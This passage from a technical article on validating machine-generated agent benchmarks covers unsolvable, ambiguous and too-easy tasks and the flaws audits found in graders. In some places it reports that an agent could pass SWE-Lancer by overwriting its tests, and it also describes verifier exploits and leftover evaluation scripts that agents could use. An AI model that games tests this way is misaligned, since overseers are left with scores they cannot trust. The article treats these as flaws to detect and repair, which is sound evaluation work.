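A builder who has such records can still apply the principle. For Deniz, the single specification could be the stored query for urgent tickets that Deniz raised or is handling. A fixed rule turns the query's conditions into the sentence "Which urgent tickets have I raised or am I handling?" Running the query gives the answer, and a program compares the ticket IDs it returns with those in the agent's reply. If someone removes the condition about handling, the wording, answer and test change together. The sentence will sound less natural than one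 written by a language model, but the rule can't change "handling" to "involved with" unnoticed.

The choice of test depends on what the task requires:

| Type of task | Suitable test | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Find facts or records | A query on the full database, compared with the values in the reply | The query and the wording mean different things |
| Make a specified change | A comparison of the states before and after | The test overlooks a side effect or rejects a valid alternative |
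| Find the best plan under rules | Checks on the rules and a comparison with the certified optimum | The specification omits or invents a rule |
| Write an email or summary | A model grader with a list of required facts, plus a check on the recipient | The grader rewards style or unrequested detail |
| Refuse a forbidden request | A check that nothing changed and that the reply declines for the right reason | An empty reply passes |

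## Finding ungrounded and unsolvable tasks

A generated task can read well and still have no answer that an agent could find. On a leaderboard, failures at such a task look the same as failures at a hard one, so the builder has to find the defective tasks before scoring any agent. These are the main defects, with invented examples from Deniz's help desk:

| Defect | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
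| Invented fact | The ground truth lists ticket T-23, which doesn't exist | A search of all the records finds no T-23 |
| Fact out of reach | The answer depends on a table that no tool returns | The fact is in the generator's context but in no tool's output |
| Two defensible answers | Deniz asks for an email to "my manager" and has both a team lead and a department manager | Careful solvers who see all the records split between two answers |
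| Conflicting records | The log marks T-22 as urgent, but an email from the same day calls it routine | Two records disagree, and no later record settles the matter |
| Stale records | The answer names whoever handled T-22 before Lena took it over | The answer matches an old record but not the current one |
| Missing permission | The answer is in a ticket that Deniz may not open | The same tool call works for Lena and fails for Deniz |

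An invented relation is harder to find than an invented ID. If the ground truth wrongly calls ticket T-31 urgent, a search will still find both "T-31" and "urgent" in the log, so a program has to check the ticket's own row.

A task's wording can also make its answer outdated. In one published EnterpriseBench task, the agent must find the employee's leave "so far this year". An agent that takes the date from its computer's clock would now look for leave in 2026, but a sandbox published in 2025 is unlikely to contain those records. Stating the date in the task, or setting the sandbox's clock to a fixed date, solves the problem.

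A missing permission is a defect when the ground truth is an answer, but some tasks leave out a permission deliberately to test whether the agent correctly refuses.

### EnterpriseBench's seven questions

In EnterpriseBench's validation step, a model answers seven yes-or-no questions about each draft and explains each answer. Grouped by what they test, they are:

| What they test | Questions |
|---|---|
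| Support in the records | **1.** Does the task fit the content of the context? **2.** Is it specific, closed-ended and answerable from the context without speculation? **4.** Does the ground truth answer the task directly, using only facts from the context? |
| Wording | **3.** Does the task avoid mentioning the context, as in "based on the logs"? **5.** Does the ground truth avoid such mentions? **6.** Do the two resemble a real exchange between an employee and an assistant? |
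| Permission | **7.** Does the task stay within the data that the employee is authorized to see? |

The questions about support can catch an invented fact, because the model is given the context. They are much less reliable at catching a task with two defensible answers. Question 4 rules out ambiguity in the ground truth, but a confident answer to an ambiguous task can still pass, such as "T-22" for the tickets Deniz is "involved with". Question 2 comes closest to catching this because it rules out vague tasks, but "involved with" doesn't look vague until someone tries to answer the task in two ways.

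None of the seven questions covers whether the agent's tools can reach the answer. The model couldn't judge that anyway, because its prompt contains only the context, the task and the ground truth, with no list of tools and no access rules. The missing access rules also weaken question 7, because the model has to guess from wording such as "my tickets" whether the employee may see the data.

The model also returns an overall verdict separate from its seven answers, and the prompt doesn't require the verdict to follow from them. A draft could get a "no" on question 4 and still pass, unless the surrounding program counts the answers itself.

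If a draft fails, the repair instructions sometimes revise the wrong part of it. A "no" on question 3, which concerns the task, leads to instructions for revising the ground truth, while a "no" on question 4, which concerns the ground truth, leads to instructions for rewriting the task. Rewriting the task can work if the existing answer is right for a narrower question, but it can't fix an invented answer. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that some errors remain in the generated tasks, and their algorithm can return a draft that never passed validation.

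To test whether a task has another possible answer, a builder can have several models answer it from the full records, without the ground truth, and compare the results. This is a better test than adding an eighth question about other answers. Checking reachability requires a program that runs the tool calls from the persona's account.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Judging a long answer with a single "yes" or "no" can miss errors in individual sentences. WinSyn, the pipeline that writes questions and emails from the hidden diaries of a simulated company, produces project status reports of about 13 sentences. A model could easily approve a report with one invented sentence.

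The pipeline of Sutradhar and colleagues therefore checks these long answers claim by claim:

1. A model writes an answer from the diaries and cites the entries it used. It sees recent entries in full and older ones as summaries.
2. The pipeline replaces the summaries of the cited entries with the full text, and the model answers again.
3. A second model, the critic, lists every claim that the diaries don't support, with a reason and a suggested correction.
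4. If the list contains anything, the pipeline rejects the answer and tries again with the critic's comments in the prompt.
5. After a fixed number of failures, it discards the question.

EnterpriseBench's loop has no such last step.

Short questions, such as who owns a piece of work, go through a different check. The checking model first looks for related tasks outside the context the answer came from, because an answer can be fully supported and still incomplete. Unlike EnterpriseBench's validation, this search could find a record that the retriever missed. The model then labels the answer "verified", "ambiguous" or "not verified" and recommends keeping, rewriting or rejecting it. These labels describe how well the diaries support the answer, so a question with a second, equally well-supported answer could still pass.

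Both checks use the diaries, which the agent under test never sees, so neither can show that the agent can find the answer.

Records that the builder adds after a check can invalidate it. WinSyn adds its distracting emails after finalizing the answers, so a model compares most of these emails with the answers to make sure the answers are still correct. The pipeline approves routine messages, such as out-of-office replies, without this comparison because they make no claims about the project's results. This seems slightly too lenient. If the diary records that an engineer fixed a bug on Tuesday, an out-of-office reply placing the engineer on leave that day would conflict with the answer to any question about who fixed it.

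### Filters and a majority vote

*OdysseyBench* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can solve its tasks. It has 602 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, email and calendars. Of these, 300 are adapted from an earlier benchmark and 302 are new. The agent receives a short statement of the goal and has to find the details in several days of earlier conversation between the user and an assistant, so a task is unsolvable if the conversation omits a necessary detail.

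The automatic screening has three parts:

1. A program removes tasks whose success criteria need a grading function that the benchmark doesn't have.
2. OpenAI's o3 model attempts each task twice, once with the full description and once with the short goal and a list of instructions for the subtasks. The task stays only if o3 succeeds both times.
3. Five copies of GPT-4.1 judge whether the goal and conversation together contain everything the agent needs, and whether the short goal gives away details that belong in the conversation. The majority decides.

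In the second part, o3 receives the subtask instructions instead of the conversation written from them, so this part doesn't quite ensure that the conversation contains enough information, although Wang and colleagues describe it that way. Only the judges look at the conversation. Suppose an instruction specifies the file name "Q3 summary" and the model that writes the conversation omits it. Then o3 can pass both attempts, while the agent under test has no way to determine the name.

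| Result of the vote | Adapted tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Contains everything needed | 81.3% | 93.7% |
| Short goal gives nothing away | 88.3% | 88.1% |
| Both | 72.7% | 83.8% |

Wang and colleagues take a pass rate above 70% as a sign of quality, which is generous. The figures imply that the judges found necessary information missing from 75 of the 602 tasks (12%). The percentages match the sizes of the published sets exactly, so the judges apparently voted on the final benchmark or a set of the same size. It is unclear whether the human editors later repaired the tasks the judges faulted.

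A majority vote helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If each of five judges is wrong about 20% of tasks, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about 6%, but if all five make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong about 20%. Five copies of one model share more mistakes than five different models would. GPT-4.1 also wrote the tasks and conversations, so as a judge it may miss the same gaps it missed when writing them.

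The human editors kept some tasks that o3 couldn't solve but that met their standards, so that the o3 filter wouldn't remove sound tasks just because they were hard.

### A solver with partial hints

TASTE, a pipeline from May 2026, can test hard tasks without requiring a model to solve them unaided. It builds new tasks for the airline, retail and telecom service desks of τ²-bench, starting from a sequence of tool names. A model then writes a customer request and database records to fit that sequence. *A Matter of TASTE* describes the checks that follow.

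Programs first confirm that every tool call has its inputs, that the records it mentions exist, that the starting data has the right format, and that the correct sequence of calls runs. A model then compares the task with the service desk's policy. Finally a verifier agent, built on Gemini 3 Flash, attempts the task in conversation with a simulated customer. It receives the correct tool calls as hints, in shuffled order and with some inputs masked. For a call with *k* inputs, the number masked is

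⌈0.3*k*⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A call with one to three inputs loses one, and a call with four to six loses two. The agent might learn that it should send a $50 voucher, for example, but not to which customer. It has to find the customer's ID and work out where this step belongs. The task passes if the agent reaches the correct final state.

Partial hints are a compromise between complete hints and none. An agent given complete hints could copy out the calls without engaging with the request, so its success would show little more than replaying the oracle solution would. Without any hints, the agent could fail a sound task just because it is hard. Partial hints are also cheap, since generating, hardening and checking a task costs about $2.50 in total.

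TASTE tested its verifier agent on τ²-bench tasks, some of which had known defects. Other researchers had already published a corrected version of the tasks. A task counted as invalid if the correction changed an action or substantially rewrote the instruction, and as valid if it had needed no correction. The test excluded tasks with only minor corrections.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Valid tasks | 42 | 77 |
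| Invalid tasks | 8 | 9 |
| Precision (share of passing tasks that are valid) | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Recall (share of valid tasks that pass) | 0.75 | 0.83 |

At these recall rates, the check throws away between a sixth and a quarter of the sound tasks. A builder who can generate more tasks may accept that loss, though the discarded ones are probably harder than average.

The slip rate, the share of invalid tasks that pass, is more useful than precision, which depends on how many tasks were invalid to begin with. *A Matter of TASTE* reports high precision and concludes that any task that passes is almost certainly valid, but the retail numbers imply that about 2 of the 9 invalid tasks (22%) passed. A recall of 0.83 fits 64 of the 77 valid tasks. For precision to be 0.97, two invalid tasks must have passed as well, since 64/66 is 0.97, while one would give 0.98 and three would give 0.96.

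Now suppose that a new pipeline produces 1,000 tasks and 400 of them are invalid:

- Of the 400 invalid tasks, 2/9 pass, which is about 89.
- Of the 600 valid tasks, 64/77 pass, which is about 499.
- The invalid share of the tasks that pass is 89/588, or about 15%.

In general, if *q* is the invalid share before the check, *s* the slip rate and *r* the recall, then

invalid share after the check = *qs* / (*qs* + (1 − *q*)*r*)

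| Invalid before the check | Invalid after it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 40% | 15% |
| 60% | 29% |

About 10% of the retail test set was invalid, which is why precision on it was 0.97. A batch fresh from a generator could have a much higher share of invalid tasks. In SaaS-Bench, only 45% of candidates passed the full review, though some of the others failed for reasons unrelated to validity.

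The slip rate is also very uncertain. None of the 8 invalid airline tasks passed, but this could be luck. With a true slip rate of *s*, the chance of no slips in eight tasks is (1 − *s*)⁸, which is still about 5% when *s* is 31%. The airline result is therefore compatible with any slip rate up to about 31% (a one-sided 95% bound). For retail, where 2 of 9 invalid tasks passed, the same bound is about 55%. At a 55% slip rate, the batch that started 40% invalid would still be about 31% invalid after the check.

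The verifier agent can be expected to pass some ambiguous tasks, because its hints come from the answer key. For example, Deniz asks for an email to "my manager". If the hint shows Lena's address as the recipient, the verifier agent will write to Lena and pass, though an agent without the hint could reasonably have written to the department manager. Masking the address would remove that clue, but the choice of inputs to mask doesn't depend on which of them would settle an ambiguity. The verifier agent is therefore a good test of whether an agent can reach the expected result, but not of whether that result is the only correct one.

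TASTE tested its finished benchmark with 11 pairings of an agent and a simulated customer, and 15 of the 278 tasks were not solved by any pairing. A manual check found all 15 valid. This is encouraging, because defective tasks should be most common among those that nobody solves. The check doesn't cover tasks with a wrong answer key that some agent matched by making the same mistake.

### How often audits find such defects

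Three audits give an idea of how common these defects are in benchmarks already in use or about to be released. Their figures can't be averaged because they are shares of different totals.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found flaws in task validity in seven of ten benchmarks, but that count doesn't show how many tasks in each benchmark were flawed. The audit does include a task-level figure for part of OSWorld, which tests agents on using desktop software. In the section on the Chrome browser, 13 of 46 tasks had broken because websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions since the benchmark's release. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the section by 28 percentage points. That estimate is better read as an upper limit, because 13 tasks are 28% of the section and the agent might not have solved all of them even if they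 had worked.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) audited 150 recorded failures on five benchmarks. Two language models from different companies reviewed each recording, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed all 74 cases where the models disagreed and 30 where they agreed.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Failures examined | Good work marked as failed | Broken task | Unclear |
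|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Desktop software | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | Copies of websites | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | Websites with images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | Business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | The open web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Broken tasks account for 4.7% of the failures (95% interval 2.3% to 9.3%), and grading errors account for 10.7%. In one broken task, an agent looking for a restaurant got an error on one search engine and then a CAPTCHA on another. Another task asked the agent to report the battery charge of a simulated computer that had no battery.

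Five of the seven broken tasks came from the open web, where pages change and sites block automated visitors. A closed sandbox such as EnterpriseBench avoids these problems. WorkArena, the closest of the five benchmarks to this kind of office work, had no wrong verdicts, but with only 24 failures, the true rate could be as high as about 12%. Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they couldn't find defective tasks that agents had passed, and the 4.7% is a share of failures, not of all tasks.

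The highest rates come from an audit of tasks that no agent had solved. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, studied the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, a set of command-line tasks. The record from September 2026 covers 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs, including failed submissions and control runs. On 125 of the tasks, no agent had passed honestly, meaning in an ordinary run with no instruction to cheat. They sorted these tasks by the first rule that applied:

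| Order | Rule | Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The author's own solution fails | Broken reference solution | 14 |
| 2 | Technical faults cause at least half of the ordinary failures | Limited by infrastructure | 8 |
| 3 | There is firm evidence that an agent can pass by getting round the verifier | Passable only by an exploit | 4 |
| 4 | The author's solution passes every time someone has run it | Certified unsolved | 78 |
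| 5 | None of the above | Solvability not certified | 21 |

Of the 125 tasks, 26 (21%) had an identified fault, and there was too little evidence to judge another 21. The labels are fairly stable but not exact. The majority vote of an automatic panel matched the human labels on 41 of 53 disputed runs. Small changes to the 50% threshold for technical faults reclassified only one to three tasks.

None of the three audits examined office tasks that a model wrote from existing records, so their rates are only a rough guide for a pipeline like EnterpriseBench's. The terminal tasks are the closest in one respect, because the record includes candidates that reviewers later rejected, and newly generated tasks are also candidates.

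### Why a zero pass rate proves so little

Two tasks from the terminal record have a pass rate of 0%. On one, called iron-codex, agents failed 33 times, and the median failed run produced about 275,000 tokens (pieces of text). The author's solution works, and technical faults don't explain most of the failures, so the pass rate may reflect a hard problem. On the other, pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 attempts ended in a technical fault before the agent had done any substantial work, so the pass rate doesn't measure the agents' ability.

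Even many genuine attempts that fail can't show that a task is impossible. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all 33 of 33 independent attempts about 18% of the time. A stronger model might also solve the task later.

A working reference solution can't show that the task is fair, either. The author's script already contains the file names, definitions and choices that the instruction should convey, so it still works if the instruction omits one of them. None of the five rules tests for missing information. Some of the 78 "certified unsolved" tasks may therefore be underspecified, and Lue Chee Lip and colleagues say that the label doesn't prove intrinsic difficulty. For 53 of the 78, the label is also based on a single successful run of the author's solution.

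How to interpret a zero solve rate depends on how the tasks were checked beforehand. All 15 of TASTE's unsolved tasks were valid after screening by the verifier agent, whereas at most 99 of the 125 unsolved terminal tasks were valid, even counting all the uncertified ones.

Zhu and colleagues recommend looking for odd patterns in trial runs, such as agents that consistently fail easy tasks. For questions with a short answer, comparing the wrong answers is useful too. A builder can run several strong models from different companies on each task, with and without partial hints:

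| With hints | Without hints | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fail | A fact, tool or permission is missing, or the task is very hard |
| Pass | Most give the same "wrong" answer | The task has a second defensible answer, or the ground truth is wrong |
| Pass | They give many different wrong answers | The task is hard but probably sound |
| Pass | Pass | The task is solvable, though all the models may share the generator's misreading |

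These signs only justify a closer look at a task. Strong models can agree on a wrong answer because the same distractor misleads them, and a valid task can still fail with hints, as about a quarter of the airline tasks did. When most models agree on an answer that differs from the ground truth, the quickest way to find out which is right is to open the records that each answer relies on.

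## Finding tasks that are too easy

A task can also fail in the opposite direction, by letting an agent pass without the ability that it should test. Tasks built from a known answer are prone to this because the model that words the question has the answer in front of it. Suppose that Deniz's help desk has an (invented) ticket T-57, which Mara raised, with the text "VPN drops after the March update". A generator could turn it into an easy task in four ways:

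- **The wording repeats the record.** "Which ticket says that the VPN drops after the March update?" A search for the question's own words finds T-57.
- **One lookup is enough.** "Who raised T-57?" takes a single tool call.
- **The instruction gives away the plan.** "Open T-57, find who raised it, then look up that person's manager" leaves the agent nothing to work out.
- **The model already knows the answer.** "What usually makes a VPN drop after an update?" needs no company records. EnterpriseBench's question board consists of reworded Stack Overflow posts, and a model may have learned the originals in training.

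A builder can also make a task easy by supplying too few records. *WorkWorlds* (2026) tested this with eight tasks in a simulated company that was built before the tasks. Experts picked the materials each task needed, typically about nine items, although in four of the tasks the employee could see 775 files. Agents then worked with either the selection or everything. They did better with the selection in seven of the eight tasks, by 8.4 percentage points on average. With the full company, agents failed 175 checks because they never reached the evidence, compared with 63 with the selection. EnterpriseBench avoids this problem because its agents search a sandbox that the team filled before generating any tasks.

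### The agent that did nothing

The clearest case of an undeserved pass is still the do-nothing agent, which passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues traced the fault to the verifier, which checks whether the database ends in the right state and, for some tasks, whether the reply contains required text. Impossible requests require no change to the database and no particular text, so an agent passes those tasks by doing nothing.

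Another trivial agent replied with the whole database and passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. The extra passes came from tasks with a required text, which could be as short as "4", because the verifier only checked whether that text appeared somewhere in the reply.

Stricter scoring doesn't lower the do-nothing agent's score. Many benchmarks report pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of *k* attempts. A real agent's score usually falls as *k* rises, but the do-nothing agent's stays at 38%. Replacing the program with a model grader doesn't necessarily help either. The correct answer to some WebArena tasks is "N/A", and the grading model accepted an empty reply.

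EnterpriseBench could have the same fault, because 25 of its 500 tasks (5%) call for a refusal. If each refusal earns full marks, an agent that refuses everything would score 0.05 overall. Vishwakarma and colleagues reported in 2025 that a real agent, built on Llama 3.1 8B in LangChain without planning, scored only 0.04 or 0.03, depending on the grader. More importantly, the agent that refuses everything would get 100% on the tasks that test whether an agent respects access rules.

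Those 25 tasks may also require little judgement from other agents. When Vishwakarma and colleagues switched off the access controls for these tasks, the models attempted the forbidden requests. This suggests that the correct refusals depended on those controls, and that an agent could pass by repeating an "Access Denied" message.

Pairing each forbidden request with a permitted one solves the first problem. If Deniz's and Mara's questions about ticket T-40 count as one success only when the agent refuses Deniz and answers Mara, an agent that refuses everyone scores zero.

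For an existing benchmark, a reader can at least subtract the trivial score. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests agents on large batches of predictions, rescales its scores so that uninformative answers earn zero. If *s* is the agent's score, *b* the trivial score and *a* the maximum, then

adjusted score = (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

The GPT-4o agent that passed 35% of τ-bench's airline tasks has an adjusted score of (35 − 38) / (100 − 38), or about −5%. The adjustment corrects the average but can't identify which of an agent's passes were deserved.

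### Four probes

A builder can look for easy tasks with four test agents, starting with the cheapest:

| Probe | What a pass suggests | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, or refuse | The verifier accepts the starting state or an empty reply | Repair the verifier |
| Answer without tools | The model knows or guesses the answer, or the wording contains it | Change the question or drop it |
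| Make one search | The wording leads straight to the record | Reword the task or label it a simple lookup |
| Run a weak model | The task won't separate stronger agents | Keep some, but limit their number |

An agent that does nothing should score zero, as Rana and Ivanov's did on all 300 tasks in ERP-Bench. A useful variation keeps the harness but replaces the model with a fixed script. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) compare such a script with models on their own ComtradeBench, in which an agent has to download trade records from an unreliable service and clean them. The script scored 96.8 out of 100, and two leading models, Claude and Kimi, each scored 97.5. The harness was retrying failed requests, removing duplicates and submitting the results, so the models had almost nothing to do.

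A separate fault was that ComtradeBench's verifier checked the form of a submission but not its content. An empty data file with a tidy log scored 0.648 out of 1, and invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones. Zhang and colleagues gave the work back to the models and compared the records with the ground truth, and both changes were needed. Eight models that had similar scores before then ranged from 0 to 0.974.

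A do-nothing agent can't find shortcuts that require an action, so reading the transcripts of ordinary runs is a better way to find them. In SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, the tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent doing this would score 100% without completing any of the jobs.

A task meant to require tools is too easy if a model can answer it without them. *TaskCraft* (Shi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) automates this check. Its pipeline generates tasks from web pages, PDFs and images, mainly as training data, starting with questions that need a single tool call. An agent with tools attempts each question in a few steps, and a model without tools attempts it separately. The pipeline keeps the question only if a judging model finds the correct answer in the agent's reply but not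 in the other model's.

At first, 54.9% of candidates passed this filter, and better prompts raised the share to 68.1%. The rejected candidates include both questions that were too easy and questions the agent couldn't answer, so these percentages don't measure how common easy questions were. Requiring an agent to succeed also removes hard tasks, but this matters less for TaskCraft because it lengthens the questions afterwards.

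One failed attempt by a bare model is weak evidence that it can't answer. A question that the model has a chance *p* of guessing correctly survives *n* independent attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Half of yes-or-no questions would survive one random guess, but only about 6% would survive four. Ticket IDs are much harder to guess. People who checked 60 of TaskCraft's single-step questions still found information leakage in seven of them (11.7%).

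The builder should also publish the bare model's score. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) measures an agent by how much of the gap it closes between the bare model's score and a specialist model's score. If the bare model scores 50, the specialist 90 and the agent 60, the agent has closed a quarter of the gap. Reporting only the 60 would make the tools look more useful than they were.

In the **single-search test**, the program enters the whole task into the search tool once and gives a model only the results. EnterpriseBench's text retriever returns five results. If the model answers correctly, the task needs only one lookup, even if the generator listed several subtasks. Such a task can stay in the benchmark because office workers do look things up, but solving it shouldn't count as evidence that an agent can plan.

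Running a weak model on a benchmark can help show whether its tasks are too easy. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, never scored above 0.16 on EnterpriseBench without being given a correct plan, so few of the tasks were trivial for it. Small models have improved since, so a builder would need to repeat the test with a current one.

Automatically generated tasks can be hard. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) ran 24 models on 750 generated tasks and counted a task as solved only if the model succeeded in all three attempts. Of these tasks, 2% were solved by all 24 models and 31% by none, so only the remaining 67% can affect the ranking.

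Removing every task that a weak model can do would leave a benchmark that no longer resembles the job. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) discards a category of tasks only if every tested agent passes every task in it, so individual easy tasks can stay. Its builders also read the transcripts and send a task back for redesign if an agent found a shortcut, such as an evaluation script left where the agent could access it.

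### Making tasks harder

*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) generates tasks from chains of tools on 28 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model then rewrites each task in vaguer wording, keeping the goal but leaving out the tool names and steps. Each task also comes with ten irrelevant servers, which add over 100 tools.

Rewriting a request to remove the plan can also remove part of the question. Suppose Deniz's request starts as "Search for tickets I raised, then for tickets I'm handling, and keep the urgent ones". Rewriting it as "Which urgent tickets have I raised or am I handling?" removes the steps without changing the answer. But "What urgent things am I dealing with?" no longer specifies which tickets count. Similarly, one of MCP-Bench's published requests is for the "five most influential research papers" of the past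 year on resistance to two melanoma drugs, and careful agents could measure influence in different ways. A model grader with a rubric may accept several lists, but only one would match a fixed ground truth.

AgentSynth, a 2025 pipeline for computer-use tasks, has a model carry out a series of small tasks and then describes the whole series as one request. The generator handles one step at a time, but the agent under test has to plan and complete them all. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time, independently, would complete a six-step chain about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). A low score on long chains may therefore come from occasional mistakes rather than from hard steps.

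TaskCraft makes a chain by replacing a name with a description. "Who directed *Interstellar*?" becomes a question about the director of the science fiction film released on November 7, 2014, so the agent has to identify the film first. Such a description can easily allow a second answer. Disney's *Big Hero 6*, an animated film about a boy and a robot, opened in American cinemas on the same day. Language models check these extensions without an agent attempting the full task. In a sample of 48, human reviewers judged 82.3% of the extensions valid.

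**Decoys and difficult customers.** TASTE, the pipeline that starts from sequences of tool names, first makes an easy version of each service-desk task and confirms that its verifier agent can solve it. It then makes the task harder in three steps, as *A Matter of TASTE* describes:

1. A model looks at each action that changes data and chooses a way to mislead the agent, based on a hand-written catalogue. For example, the customer may demand something that the policy forbids.
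2. It adds decoy records, such as a flight on the right route with no free seats.
3. It rewrites the simulated customer's instructions to exploit the decoys. The correct tool calls stay the same.

In the easy version of one task, a Gold member named Liam Cohen cooperates and gives both reservation numbers. In the harder version, he makes the agent find them, has two similar bookings to the New York area, insists on paying with a card that isn't on file and claims to be a Platinum member. The verifier agent attempts the harder version too. If that version keeps failing the checks, the pipeline tries a milder one and finally falls back on the easy task, so the finished set may include some of the original easy tasks.

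For the airline and retail tasks, the paper gives relative drops. Two agents' success rates fell by 36% to 55% when Gemini 3 rewrote the tasks and by 16% to 37% when GPT-5.2 did, so the team chose Gemini. It gives absolute rates for an adaptation to AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps and there is no customer:

| Agent | Original tasks (24) | Easy version (50) | Hardened version (50) |
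|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 86% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 84% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.2% | 84% | 60% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 41.7% | 84% | 54% |

The hardened tasks are clearly more difficult, but they barely separate the agents. The agents' scores on them lie within ten points of each other, and each score has a standard error of about seven points. The 24 original tasks separated DeepSeek 3.1 from the other agents much better. A builder who tracks only the drop in average score could miss this loss of separation.

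### Tuning difficulty with one model family

Filtering tasks with a single model can change how models rank. Suppose models A and B each solve 60 of 100 tasks, 45 of them in common, and the builder removes every task that A solves. A solves none of the remaining 40 tasks and B solves 15, or about 38%, so B looks far better than A even though they tied on the full set.

TASTE could have a subtler form of this problem. Gemini 3 Flash wrote and checked its service-desk tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro made them harder. The table compares airline success rates on a corrected version of τ²-bench with those on TASTE's tasks, for two models in the role of the customer:

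| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash as customer | Change | GPT-5.2 as customer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 → 0.34 | −53% | 0.82 → 0.56 | −32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.58 → 0.21 | −64% | 0.66 → 0.36 | −45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.57 → 0.49 | −14% | 0.58 → 0.34 | −41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 → 0.64 | −11% | not tested | – |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.49 → 0.41 | −16% | 0.48 → 0.36 | −25% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.50 → 0.13 | −74% | 0.36 → 0.10 | −72% |

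With Gemini as the customer, Gemini 3 Flash falls from joint first place with Claude to fourth. Its score dropped 38 points and Claude's dropped 8. This 30-point difference is probably not just luck, since its standard error is about 13 if the four scores are independent and each comes from one run of 50 tasks. Gemini's score also fell more than Claude's on the retail tasks (−50% and −19%) and the telecom tasks (−39% and −11%).

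The results don't show that tasks made with Gemini exploit Gemini's weaknesses. Qwen, which comes from a different company, had the largest drop in score. When GPT-5.2 played the customer, Gemini 3 Flash still ranked first, and its score fell less than GPT-5.2's. Changing only the customer moved Gemini 3 Flash's score on the same new tasks from 0.34 to 0.56.

TASTE's airline tasks are also longer. They average about 11 tool calls, while the originals average fewer than three, so the drops in score reflect task length as well as decoys and difficult customers. An agent that handles long conversations well would have a smaller drop, whichever model wrote the tasks.

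A proper test would have models from several companies separately harden the same easy tasks, then run every agent on every version. The suspicion would be justified if each agent did worst on the version hardened by its own family. The AppWorld adaptation provides only weak evidence. Its difficulty was tuned against Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which lost 34 and 30 points, while the two DeepSeek models lost 24 and 30. With 50 tasks, that difference is too small to mean much.

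Until someone runs such a test, builders can reduce the risk by filtering with models from several companies and dropping a task as too easy only when all of them solve it. They should also name the models they used to build the set, so readers can treat those models' scores with more caution.

### How difficult EnterpriseBench was

Vishwakarma and colleagues tested EnterpriseBench in 2025 with models from 2024, so their scores say little about current agents. They are still useful for understanding what made the tasks hard. The headline result was that the best agent completed 41.8% of the tasks without being given a plan. For two agents in LangChain, the paper also separates tasks with fewer than three subtasks from the rest:

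| Agent | Subtasks | Reasoning between tool calls | With a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Fewer than three | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | Three or more | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| o1-mini | Fewer than three | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| o1-mini | Three or more | 0.26 | 0.39 |

The paper labels the last column only "w/ Planning", which probably refers to the correct plan, because the scores are too high for the other planning methods.

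Giving agents a correct plan widened the gap between short and long tasks, from 18 points to 26 for GPT-4o and from 18 to 28 for o1-mini. The gap should have narrowed if long tasks were hard mainly because agents planned badly, so carrying out a long plan was evidently difficult too.

An analysis of 100 tasks suggests why. Human graders sorted the 69 failures of the o1-mini agent, which worked without a supplied plan. The last column of this table is a judgement about what a plan could prevent, not a result from the paper.

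| Failure | Tasks | Would a correct plan prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Split the task into the wrong steps | 20 | Yes |
| Chose the wrong tool or application | 18 | Often, if the plan names the tool |
| Left out important details | 14 | No |
| Invented facts | 8 | No |
| Combined the results wrongly at the end | 7 | No |
| Retrieved incomplete or irrelevant records | 2 | Rarely |

Preventing only the first kind of failure would raise the success rate from 31% to 51%, and preventing the first two would raise it to 69%. With the correct plan, the same agent scored 0.51 or 0.47 on the full benchmark, depending on the grader. Those scores may include partial credit, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the agent still chose wrong tools or made new mistakes later in the plan.

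Some failures may also have been the benchmark's fault. The scores by department, here for the o1-mini agent in DSPy with GPT-4 as the grader, give a strong hint:

| Department | Reasoning between tool calls | With the correct plan |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Human resources | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| IT | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| Business operations | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Sales | 0.20 | 0.20 |

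The plan made no difference on the sales tasks. None of the ten agents scored above 0.27 with it, and in LangChain the small Llama 3.1 8B (0.23) did slightly better than o1-mini (0.21). If neither a stronger model nor the supplied plan helps, the tasks probably have a problem beyond difficulty. Their reference answers or plans may be wrong, or they may depend on records that no tool returns, such as invoices. Someone could check by following the supplied plan by hand for a few sales tasks and noting where it fails.

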